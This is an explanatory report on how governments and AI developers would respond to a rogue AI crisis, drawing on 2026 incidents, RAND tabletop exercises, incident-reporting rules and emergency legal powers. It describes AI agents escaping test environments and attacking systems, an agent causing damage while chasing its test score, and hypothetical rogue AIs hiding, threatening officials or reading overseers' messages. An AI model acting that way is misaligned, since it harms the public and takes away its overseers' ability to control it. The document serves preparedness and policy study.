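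The pauses were short, though they did set the companies back somewhat, and OpenAI says its new requirements slow down releases. By 18 November, seven weeks after training resumed, OpenAI had published risk ratings for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and put it in the "high" tier for AI self-improvement. The companies themselves chose when to pause and when to resume, and no government seems to have had a say in either decision.

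### Do warnings move governments?

The events of autumn 2026 give some support to the view that incidents move governments to act. Within four months of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was facing inquiries from a senator and a lawsuit from California, and Australia had held its hearing. The US President, who had just dismissed guardrails, signed an agreement on internal controls and auditors. By comparison, Reagan took fifteen months to respond to the film *WarGames* with a directive on computer security.

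Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that such reactions will come in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the failure. Governments usually regulate after disasters, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, governments would have to act on much less serious warnings, while companies were still making money from each improvement. They still think action is possible, since they campaign for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence.

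The events of 2026 fit Yudkowsky and Soares's view better than the number of inquiries suggests. None of the official responses required anyone to stop building more capable models. The accord is voluntary, and California's lawsuit is about how OpenAI tests its models and what it tells the public. A government could win all of these cases and still leave companies free to build the kind of system Yudkowsky and Soares fear. But their argument also depends on superintelligence being possible soon and nearly certain to be lethal, which the incidents do not establish. Someone who expects AI to improve more slowly could conclude from the same four months that institutions were starting to work at a normal speed.

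When Bonta announced the lawsuit, he dismissed talk of science-fiction "rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That was a sensible approach for a prosecutor, because OpenAI is easy to find, has money and must answer in court. But it means that the strongest official response of the year was aimed at corporate negligence. A lawsuit would have been much harder to use against copies of an open-weight model running on computers whose owners nobody could identify.

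These incidents are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a catastrophe, mainly because they did so little harm. Nobody is known to have died, no city lost power, and in the Hugging Face case the victim had stopped the attack before telling the public. Officials could therefore wait for reports and hold hearings. If hospitals were failing, they might act much faster, as governments often do when people can see the damage. But they might also respond much worse, with damaged communications and an adversary reading their messages. The 2026 cases don't show which would happen, because no president or prime minister had to make an emergency decision in any of them.

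The agents also did not fight back as a system with long-term plans might. Those that attacked Hugging Face had no apparent interest in what governments did. A rogue AI trying to stay in power could threaten officials, offer them something or impersonate the company they were calling for help. If the more capable agents were better at hiding, the known cases would make the problem look easier to contain than it is.

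The delays are more likely to carry over to a real crisis, because they came from a lack of information rather than from officials taking the incidents lightly. Government departments could not see into the developers' test environments, and the developers did not know what their agents were doing. A large attack on a power grid would not take 84 days to come to light. It would be obvious within minutes, but finding out what was behind it could take much longer. Hugging Face knew that it had caught an autonomous AI agent system, but it did not learn whose it was until 20 July, four days after the agents' owner had contacted it to ask about the attack.

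## What do officials do when they rehearse a rogue AI crisis?

Tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers and talk through a scripted crisis, are the closest thing to evidence of how a president or prime minister would handle a rogue AI emergency. The most relevant is Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025. In every run, participants debated who was behind the attack, wanted to shut down the machines at risk, and doubted that the US government could do it.

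### The "Day After" method

RAND researchers developed the "Day After" format well before the current concern about AI, and a 2003 RAND book devotes a chapter to the format. In the AI version, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours without preparing. In Robot Insurgency, participants played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level body of the US National Security Council that advises the President in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and led the meeting. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today.

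Each exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the group on the crisis, and participants ask questions, discuss options their fictional staff have prepared and recommend a response to the President. In the second, the story moves forward, usually for the worse, and participants repeat these steps before looking back at their earlier advice. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis. A notetaker records the judgments the discussion depended on, the capabilities participants wanted and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished somebody had written.

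The effects of very advanced AI are so uncertain that Smith and colleagues expect US policy to develop mainly in response to particular incidents. They give this as the reason RAND rehearses crises instead of only proposing laws. By autumn 2025, RAND had run 52 of these exercises using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. He says the goal is to prepare for crises, not to predict them.

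### The Robot Insurgency scenario

The crisis begins with a huge cyberattack on machines and facilities run by software, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruptions across the United States, and a fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible.

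A week later in the story, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun taking control of factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

RAND recruited 50 participants for the four runs, but only 17 were current or former government officials:

| Run | Current or former officials | RAND and other analysts | Total |
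|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The 17 officials were well qualified. Seven were current or former principals, and the former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations. But 11 of the 17 took part in the fourth run, the only one that resembled a real government meeting. In the third run, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts.

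This matters when participants say that the government has no plan for something. A junior analyst may simply not know about the plan, whereas a former deputy secretary probably would. Smith and colleagues do not report the fourth run separately, but for many of the points they say how many runs raised them. Anything that came up in all four must have come up among the officials too:

| Runs | What participants raised |
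|---|---|
| All four | Who was responsible; whether more attacks would follow; how to shut down selected machines; how to strike back at the AI; backups for critical infrastructure; cooperation with China |
| Two | How the public would react and what to tell it; the security and civil rights problems of built-in shutdown switches |
| One | The likelihood that the AI had compromised ordinary communications |

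By the second turn, the agents had spread through the world's networks, and every group wanted to coordinate with companies and foreign governments on a large scale. Surprisingly, only one group is on record as pointing out that the AI had probably compromised the telephones and email the groups would use (last row).

### The attribution dilemma

In Robot Insurgency, what participants wanted to do depended largely on attribution, or who or what had carried out the attack. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

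Participants thought they would have to choose among these responses. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for deep cooperation against an AI. The conflict is sharpest between blaming China and blaming anyone else, because responding to either terrorists or a rogue AI calls for Chinese help. Mistaking terrorists for an AI would waste time, but blaming China for an AI's actions could start a war with the country whose help the United States most needed.

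A simple calculation shows how sure officials would need to be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that mobilising against an innocent China would do four times as much harm as failing to mobilise against a guilty one. If *p* is the probability that China did it, mobilising is the better choice only when:

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4, so *p* > 80%

An adviser who thought the two errors equally bad would mobilise at anything above 50%. Advisers with different thresholds could therefore agree on a 70% chance that China was guilty and still give the President opposite advice. Better intelligence would settle the argument only if it moved the probability above both thresholds or below both.

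Officials could also wait for more evidence. But participants in every run feared further attacks, and they said that uncertainty about those attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

The script resolves this difficulty by telling participants after a week who was responsible. That timetable is plausible, since Hugging Face learned after nine days whose agents had attacked it. But in that case OpenAI came forward, and a rogue AI might not have an owner who does. Real intelligence agencies might also be unsure. If they reported a 70% chance that an AI was responsible, with China the next most likely culprit, the argument from the first turn would continue into the second.

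The script also includes no claim of responsibility. A first-turn message from a self-declared AI ruler would have given participants the answer they were looking for, whoever had really sent it. Robot Insurgency therefore doesn't show how officials would treat an AI that said it was in charge, but it suggests they would be under great pressure to decide quickly whether to believe it.

### What participants would do whoever was responsible

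Participants looked for "no-regret" actions, which would make sense whoever had launched the attack. They suggested strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications systems. They also suggested isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

These suggestions are reasonable, but officials could still regret a "no-regret" measure. If they isolated a data centre that turned out to be clean, they could needlessly cut off hospitals and banks that use it. Participants expected their emergency measures to have large economic and social side effects, but did not know how large, and asked for estimates. Officials would presumably be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew the harm would be manageable.

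The suggestions also differ in how soon they would help. A government can isolate a data centre within hours if it knows which one and the owner cooperates. Strengthening a power grid's defences can take years, and by the second turn the agents were already inside many of the systems that participants wanted to protect.

### What participants lacked

Most of all, participants wanted to be able to shut down some machines without shutting down all of them. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they said the government would first need to find out which ones were in use. Lacking anything more precise, they turned to the Department of Homeland Security's list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include dams, food and finance. The list is too broad to be much help in deciding what to shut down first. The companies that make and operate the machines would also have to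 cooperate, and some are foreign.

Participants also wanted to strike back at the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. They suggested capturing copies of the AI for study, which might reveal where it came from, whether the attack was an accident and perhaps the silent agents' goals. But many noted that most people able to do this work are at private AI companies. The government would also depend on network owners for information about what the agents were doing.

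Participants also asked for ways to deter hostile states, which could take advantage of the chaos even if they had not caused it. They wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up beforehand so that both sides would be familiar with the threat. The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles what the participants had asked for a year earlier.

Some of these wishes conflict. In every run, some participants argued that only AI could defend against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted a plan for continuing AI development during the crisis. That development needs data centres, which other participants wanted to isolate. Before it fully understood how the agents were spreading, a government would have to decide which computers it trusted enough to leave running.

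Participants also wanted plans for rapid diplomacy and rules of engagement for fighting an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. In two runs they asked for a public messaging strategy, though they disagreed about what civilians should do. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had spread as far as it had in the script, which is why they put so much emphasis on preparation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had also recommended that governments develop emergency protocols for such cases.

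### Exercises with European officials

RAND has also tested officials in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND's European branch developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each exercise put 15 to 20 senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands or France in the role of cabinet ministers. At least 45 officials therefore took part, compared with 17 in Robot Insurgency.

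The European crisis involved criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, rather than a loss of control. The government had publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. In the second turn, another developer released an open-weight model with the same capabilities and few safeguards. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it had no similar power over people who had already downloaded the rival model.

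The American participants knew from the 26 deaths in Los Angeles that they were in a crisis, and they argued about who had attacked them. The Europeans spent time debating whether they were in a crisis at all. They had no agreed threshold for when a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks becomes a national emergency rather than a routine problem. In this respect their scenario was closer to the real breakouts of 2026, which did limited damage and came to light gradually.

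The exercise was also realistic in that the fictional governments could not assess FlowGPT independently and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. California later made a similar complaint about getting little information from OpenAI. Shamir and colleagues report that officials wanted their own technical experts and more regular access to developers' information, and that public funding and contracts could give governments the leverage to get it. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the organisers, already does this kind of technical work, so it had a stake in that conclusion. But participants in Robot Insurgency asked for much the same thing.

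Officials found it more useful to give specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk than to stay silent or issue a general warning. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. International negotiation was too slow to help during the crisis.

The exercises are weaker evidence about a rogue AI, because criminals have names and bank accounts and fear prison. Police could have ended many of the attacks in the first turn by arresting people. The open-weight model is closer to a rogue AI, but somebody still has to run it and tell it what to do.

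### Rehearsing with uncertain claims

None of these exercises included an AI that claimed power, but one RAND scenario tested how officials would handle a dramatic claim about AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI roughly means an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. An American company then says its system has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for support.

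Participants had to judge whether the company was right, and the government had no quick way to check. Their advice depended heavily on what they already believed. Those most afraid of falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Those more worried about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting lead also favoured faster action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

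A company asking for money is very different from an AI demanding obedience. Still, the result suggests that officials would not agree on how to respond to a claim nobody can verify, because each adviser would rely on their existing opinion about AI and China.

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation in Washington. Participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors such as China. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) says they first received ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system, then signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI.

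One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for responding to any of it, and that it seemed impossible to write one that would cover every possible threat. His second point is a reason not to simply write a playbook for each scenario. A plan for a rogue AI that attacks robots would be little use if the real one emptied bank accounts, but a secure telephone network would help in both cases.

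Attribution can be difficult even when the culprit is familiar. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploited American anger about AI and jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to act. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without good communication with federal agencies. The players included law students and academics as well as former federal officials, so the games don't show how quickly a real government would act, though it would have the same ambiguous evidence.

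### What the exercises cannot show

The four Robot Insurgency runs lasted about eight hours in total, an average of two hours each. In that time, participants can notice that nobody knows how to shut down a city's drones, but they can't go and find out. In a real crisis, officials would call their departments, argue for days and change their minds. They would also be tired and frightened, and some would be worrying about their families. Participants in a tabletop exercise can recommend a drastic shutdown without facing its consequences.

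The participants were not typical either. RAND mainly invited people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, and added others recommended by earlier invitees and AI policy experts. A real Principals Committee might include someone who had never thought about a rogue AI, or who agreed with Donald Trump that the idea of an AI takeover was a hoax. The President could also reject the committee's advice, but nobody in Robot Insurgency played the President.

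The format of these games encourages complaints about missing capabilities. Notetakers listen for capabilities and plans that participants want, so it would be surprising if they recorded none. Other RAND games have led to overlapping recommendations. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, based on 26 games about economic disruption, also recommends that governments learn to evaluate AI systems independently. The games share a method and an organiser, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent exercises would be.

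Smith and colleagues planned to rerun Robot Insurgency with some of the things participants had asked for, such as a way to attribute the attack quickly. Comparing the two versions would be more informative than collecting more requests. For example, if participants with fast attribution still disagreed about China, attribution would matter less than the 2025 runs suggest. RAND has since completed many more games on related subjects, and its *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 of them, held between June 2025 and February 2026.

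Robot Insurgency's most important limitation is that nobody plays the AI. The agents follow a script, whatever participants recommend. If a group decides to isolate a data centre, nobody responds by moving the agents elsewhere or threatening to cut off a city's water. The exercise can therefore show whether officials have a plan, but not whether it would work against an opponent that reacts.

Some games have a person play the AI, including one run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Unlike a script, a person can hide, bluff and exploit the other players' mistakes. But the player has to guess how an AI would behave, and may draw on the same films that impressed Reagan and Biden. No human can play a superintelligence convincingly, because they would have to be as intelligent as it is to think of its best moves. If officials beat the human player, they learn that their plan works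 against a clever person for two or three hours, which doesn't show that it would work against a superintelligence.

Longer games can show how a crisis might develop. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, held over four years. The recurring lessons were that races to build AI are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial to reducing catastrophic risks, and that the interests of companies and countries are hard to reconcile. These lessons are more about how the world might lose control of AI than about what a cabinet would do afterwards.

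### Exercises that governments run themselves

Governments regularly rehearse cyberattacks and other emergencies, but none appears to have published results from its own exercise on losing control of an AI. They may have held such exercises in secret. The publicly known exercises have dealt with related problems.

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. They worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information. Such practice would be useful if an agent broke into a company, but the scenario did not cover how to respond to an AI that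 nobody could stop.

European exercises are larger and more conventional. Cyber Europe 2026 tested how more than 5,000 participants responded to cyberattacks on railways and shipping, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). In the autumn, the EU and its member states rehearsed several crises at once, including hybrid threats, which combine methods such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The Brussels Times' *EU concludes major crisis drill tackling hybrid threats, NATO coordination testing* (2026) reports that the exercise also tested coordination with NATO.

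Britain plans to hold its largest home defence exercise in decades in 2027. Ministers and officials will practise responding to hybrid attacks using a new version of the Government War Book, the framework for handling major national emergencies, according to London Loves Business' *‘Testing the refreshed government War Book’*. Officials would face many of the same decisions if a rogue AI attacked power stations, at least at first. But hybrid attacks usually have a hostile state behind them, and officials who have practised looking for one might be more inclined to blame a state for the AI's attack.

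The G7 group of rich democracies plans to rehearse AI risks more directly. Its finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on attacks by advanced AI in October 2026, according to *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026). By 17 October they had not announced a date, according to *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026). Finance ministries and central banks already know how to deal with a bank run, whatever starts it, but they have less experience with an attacker that might be running on the banks' own computers.

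### The developers' private planning

AI companies also rehearse disasters. On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe (reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Axios that something like this would happen within six to 12 months.

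The catastrophe could begin when agents escape a company's test environment or someone finds a new way to misuse an available model, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios but said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

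The planning that Axios describes is mostly about politics. Executives expect a public and political revolt, in which Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI. They also expect a shutdown to be difficult, partly because the economy depends heavily on AI investment and people can already download many open-weight models. They mainly educate members of Congress. They do not think regulation can pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

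The prediction of a disaster within a year deserves some scepticism. Insiders know more than outsiders about what their models can do, but they also work among people who share their worries, and Axios does not say how many it asked. In September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

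In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that no leading company had a "coherent, actionable plan" for controlling increasingly powerful systems, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). That judgment is partly out of date because OpenAI has since built its faster shutdown system. But the private exercises that Axios describes would not show whether such a system works, because they plan for a backlash rather than for stopping an AI.

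AI company executives could make a government's job harder. Participants in RAND's exercises expected to rely on AI companies for expertise and information in the first hours of a crisis. But the executives would also be trying to limit the political damage to their companies. If one of their own models might be responsible, they would have a strong reason to wait until they were certain before telling anybody.

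## Who would decide, and under what plans and powers?

An AI's announcement that it was in charge would have no legal effect. Presidents and ministers would stay in office, and existing law would determine who could order a company to stop a model or a utility to cut off a data centre. But legislators wrote most of these laws before AI agents existed, and one of the strongest American powers can be used only during a war or the threat of one. No government appears to have published a plan specifically for an AI that has escaped human control.

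### What a developer has to report

The first person to notice a problem might be an engineer on a developer's security team. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance for developers, titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST is the federal standards institute, and CISA is the cybersecurity agency that ran the 2024 tabletop exercise. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI. On 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to use the new term in official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

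The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The Hugging Face attack was both kinds of incident, but an agent could cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a robot arm without permission.

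"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an adversary directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent read. In the first hours, the engineer may not know whether an agent has gone rogue or a criminal has hijacked it. A company that waited to find out which definition applied would miss the period when a warning was most useful.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises what the company should do next. The company should shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, and preserve the model weights and logs. People should verify the key facts, and any AI that helps them should come from a different model family from the suspect agent. The company should also tell anyone whose systems the agent compromised and file any legally required reports, including to CISA and the police. After that, it can volunteer AI-specific details to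 specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The officials best able to understand the report may therefore be the last to receive it, or may never receive it, because all these practices are voluntary.

### How quickly the government would hear

Some legal deadlines are short. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare several of those for AI developers, and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026) gives an unusually strict one for cyber incidents:

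| Rule | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus's cybersecurity rules | A reportable cyber incident | 6 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report |
| California's SB 53 | "Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
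| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

The 15-day reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, so federal officials might hear about those incidents second-hand.

A deadline also does little until somebody notices the incident. In the Medicare case, a 24-hour deadline starting when OpenAI discovered the intrusion would have cut Australia's wait from 84 days to 55.

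Even 24 hours is a long time in an attack. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine they compromised to a second, Cyprus Mail reports. The fastest took 27 seconds. At the average pace, an intruder moving from one machine to the next could reach about 50 in a day. Reporting laws can help a government organise its response, but the developer or the victim would have to interrupt the attack.

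*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would let the government do more in response to a report. Developers would have to make a "national security case" for an advanced system before releasing it, and anything that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. They would notify an agency of incidents within 24 hours so that it could coordinate emergency containment. The agency could then demand the information it needed to investigate, and could require other developers to improve their security. The power to demand information might have helped California in its dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas.

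### Who would brief the President

In the United States, a report of a rogue AI would probably enter the system for cyberattacks. A draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan by CISA (2025) divides the work into four parts. Under a 2016 presidential directive, CISA leads in helping victims protect their systems, and the FBI leads in investigating the attacker. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence, and the affected organisation manages its own recovery. For a serious incident, the agencies form a joint coordination group, and National Security Council staff bring decisions to the Principals Committee and the President.

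CISA describes the plan as a flexible framework rather than a step-by-step manual, because every incident is different. It would put the right agencies in contact, but it leaves the hardest decisions in a rogue AI crisis to the people responding. The developer would be in an especially awkward position, because it could be a victim, a suspect and the government's best source of technical advice at the same time.

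On 4 October 2026, Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Neither list includes anyone from the Department of Homeland Security, which contains CISA, or from the Energy Department, which can issue emergency orders for the power grid.

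The force will review how agencies learn of AI breaches and other failures, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its report is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump did not say what powers the force itself would have. Clayton has emphasised the danger of falling behind other countries, so it is unclear how much the force will focus on emergencies.

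The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the task force's founding memorandum, which aims to prevent misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and dishonest people or companies. The list of threats does not include an AI acting alone, which is natural for a department that prosecutes people.

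### What the President could order

The broadest American emergency power over communications is section 706 of the Communications Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as "War powers of President". It lets the President close radio stations, plausibly including mobile phone masts, during war or "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". But closing wire facilities, plausibly including internet cables, requires "a state or threat of war involving the United States".

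| Power | Main legal test | Does it cover a rogue AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Close or take over radio stations | War, public peril, disaster or other national emergency | Yes, if the harm is serious enough |
| Close or take over wire facilities | War or the threat of war | Doubtful, because the test was written for wars between countries |
| Give emergency orders to the power grid | A "malicious act", physical attack or solar storm | Probably, though lawyers could dispute malice |

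The wire and radio powers differ because of their history. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor, and a congressional report recommended it for "time of war or threat of war". In 1951 Congress clarified that the radio power covered equipment that enemies could use for navigation.

A President who blamed China for an AI's attack could proclaim a threat of war and close the cables, while one who correctly blamed the AI would first have to argue that an AI can wage war. The section does not define war, and a court might well defer to the President in an emergency. But White House lawyers would still find it easier to justify closing the cables, the strongest measure, if the President blamed China, and this creates an incentive to do so.

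The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls section 706 "little used and largely forgotten". Gigafact reports that some people think it gives the President an internet kill switch, and that Senator Rand Paul and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to amend it. A company that disobeyed an order would face a fine of at most $5,000, unless it meant to harm the country or help a foreign one. Its executives could go to prison for a year, which would probably deter them more than the fine. According to FEMA's *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*, the section also provides the legal basis for sending government warnings over radio, television and mobile networks. If the President closed the phone masts to stop an AI, people might not receive the alert explaining the shutdown.

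The power over the grid is newer, dating from 2015. The U.S. Code defines a grid security emergency to include "a malicious act using electronic communication" that disrupts essential equipment or is about to do so. Once the President identifies such an emergency in writing, the Energy Secretary can give orders to grid companies without notice or a hearing. The orders last up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew them only if the President confirms in writing that they are still necessary. *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies* emphasises that the Secretary can issue orders when an attack is imminent, before any outage.

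Congress evidently had people in mind when it wrote "malicious". An agent that damaged a power station while trying to raise its test score would not be malicious in any ordinary sense. Congress did include solar storms, the one cause without a human attacker, but did not mention malfunctioning software. In practice, the Secretary would probably act first and let the courts settle the question later. A more important limit is that the orders must protect or restore the grid's reliability. The Secretary could plausibly order a utility to disconnect a data centre if an AI there was attacking the grid, but the order would be harder to justify if the AI was emptying bank accounts.

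Other laws apply to private companies, but they fit a rogue AI imperfectly. Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report safety tests. That law is better suited to obtaining goods and information than to making a company stop what it is doing. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most American sanctions, applies only to threats that come wholly or substantially from "outside the United States", so it might not cover an AI that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco.

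### A real order to a developer

The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw advanced models, though not because they had escaped. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that Anthropic received an order at 5.21 pm on 12 June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to the two models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for every customer the same day.

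LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the order relied on export controls, which had previously focused on chips and manufacturing tools. The order shows that officials can put an old law to a new use and get results within hours when the company cooperates. But because it concerned customers' access, it would not have stopped a copy of the model running on somebody else's computers.

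It also shows how little evidence officials might offer. Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and that the government had described one way around Fable 5's safeguards, but only verbally. The company believed the order was a misunderstanding. It was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the government needs the power to block models in extraordinary situations, but wants to protect those decisions from "impulse and political favoritism". In a real emergency, a developer that suspected a political motive might obey slowly or go to court.

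### Britain, the EU, China and Australia

British law better fits an AI that no human controls. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency to include "an event or situation which threatens serious damage to human welfare", such as a disruption of money, energy or communications. This definition doesn't require war or malicious action. Ministers can make temporary regulations with much of the force of an Act of Parliament if the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

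No government used these powers in the Act's first twenty years, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ministers would probably meet in COBR, the crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, to discuss whether to use them. COBR brings together ministers, officials and outside experts, but it has no legal powers of its own, so the relevant minister still has to give the order.

The European Union has more specific rules about AI but less power in an emergency. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office in the European Commission. The Commission can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. For large cyberattacks, the EU has a "cyber blueprint", a non-binding recommendation adopted in 2025. National technical teams share information through one network, senior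 cybersecurity officials coordinate through another, and governments take political decisions in the Council. Police, armed forces and national security remain mainly the responsibility of member states, so if a rogue AI attacked several of them, the EU could help them coordinate but could not simply take command.

China has gone furthest in naming AI as a possible national emergency. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a subject for "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues report that a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. A separate Chinese framework lists preventing loss of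 control as one of its principles.

Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by two members of the charity Good Ancestors, concludes that China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. That overstates China's preparation if it means a plan for a rogue AI. Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for catastrophic risks remain underdeveloped. Even if a plan lists AI as a hazard, a provincial governor would still need instructions for responding to an AI that copies itself across the province's computers.

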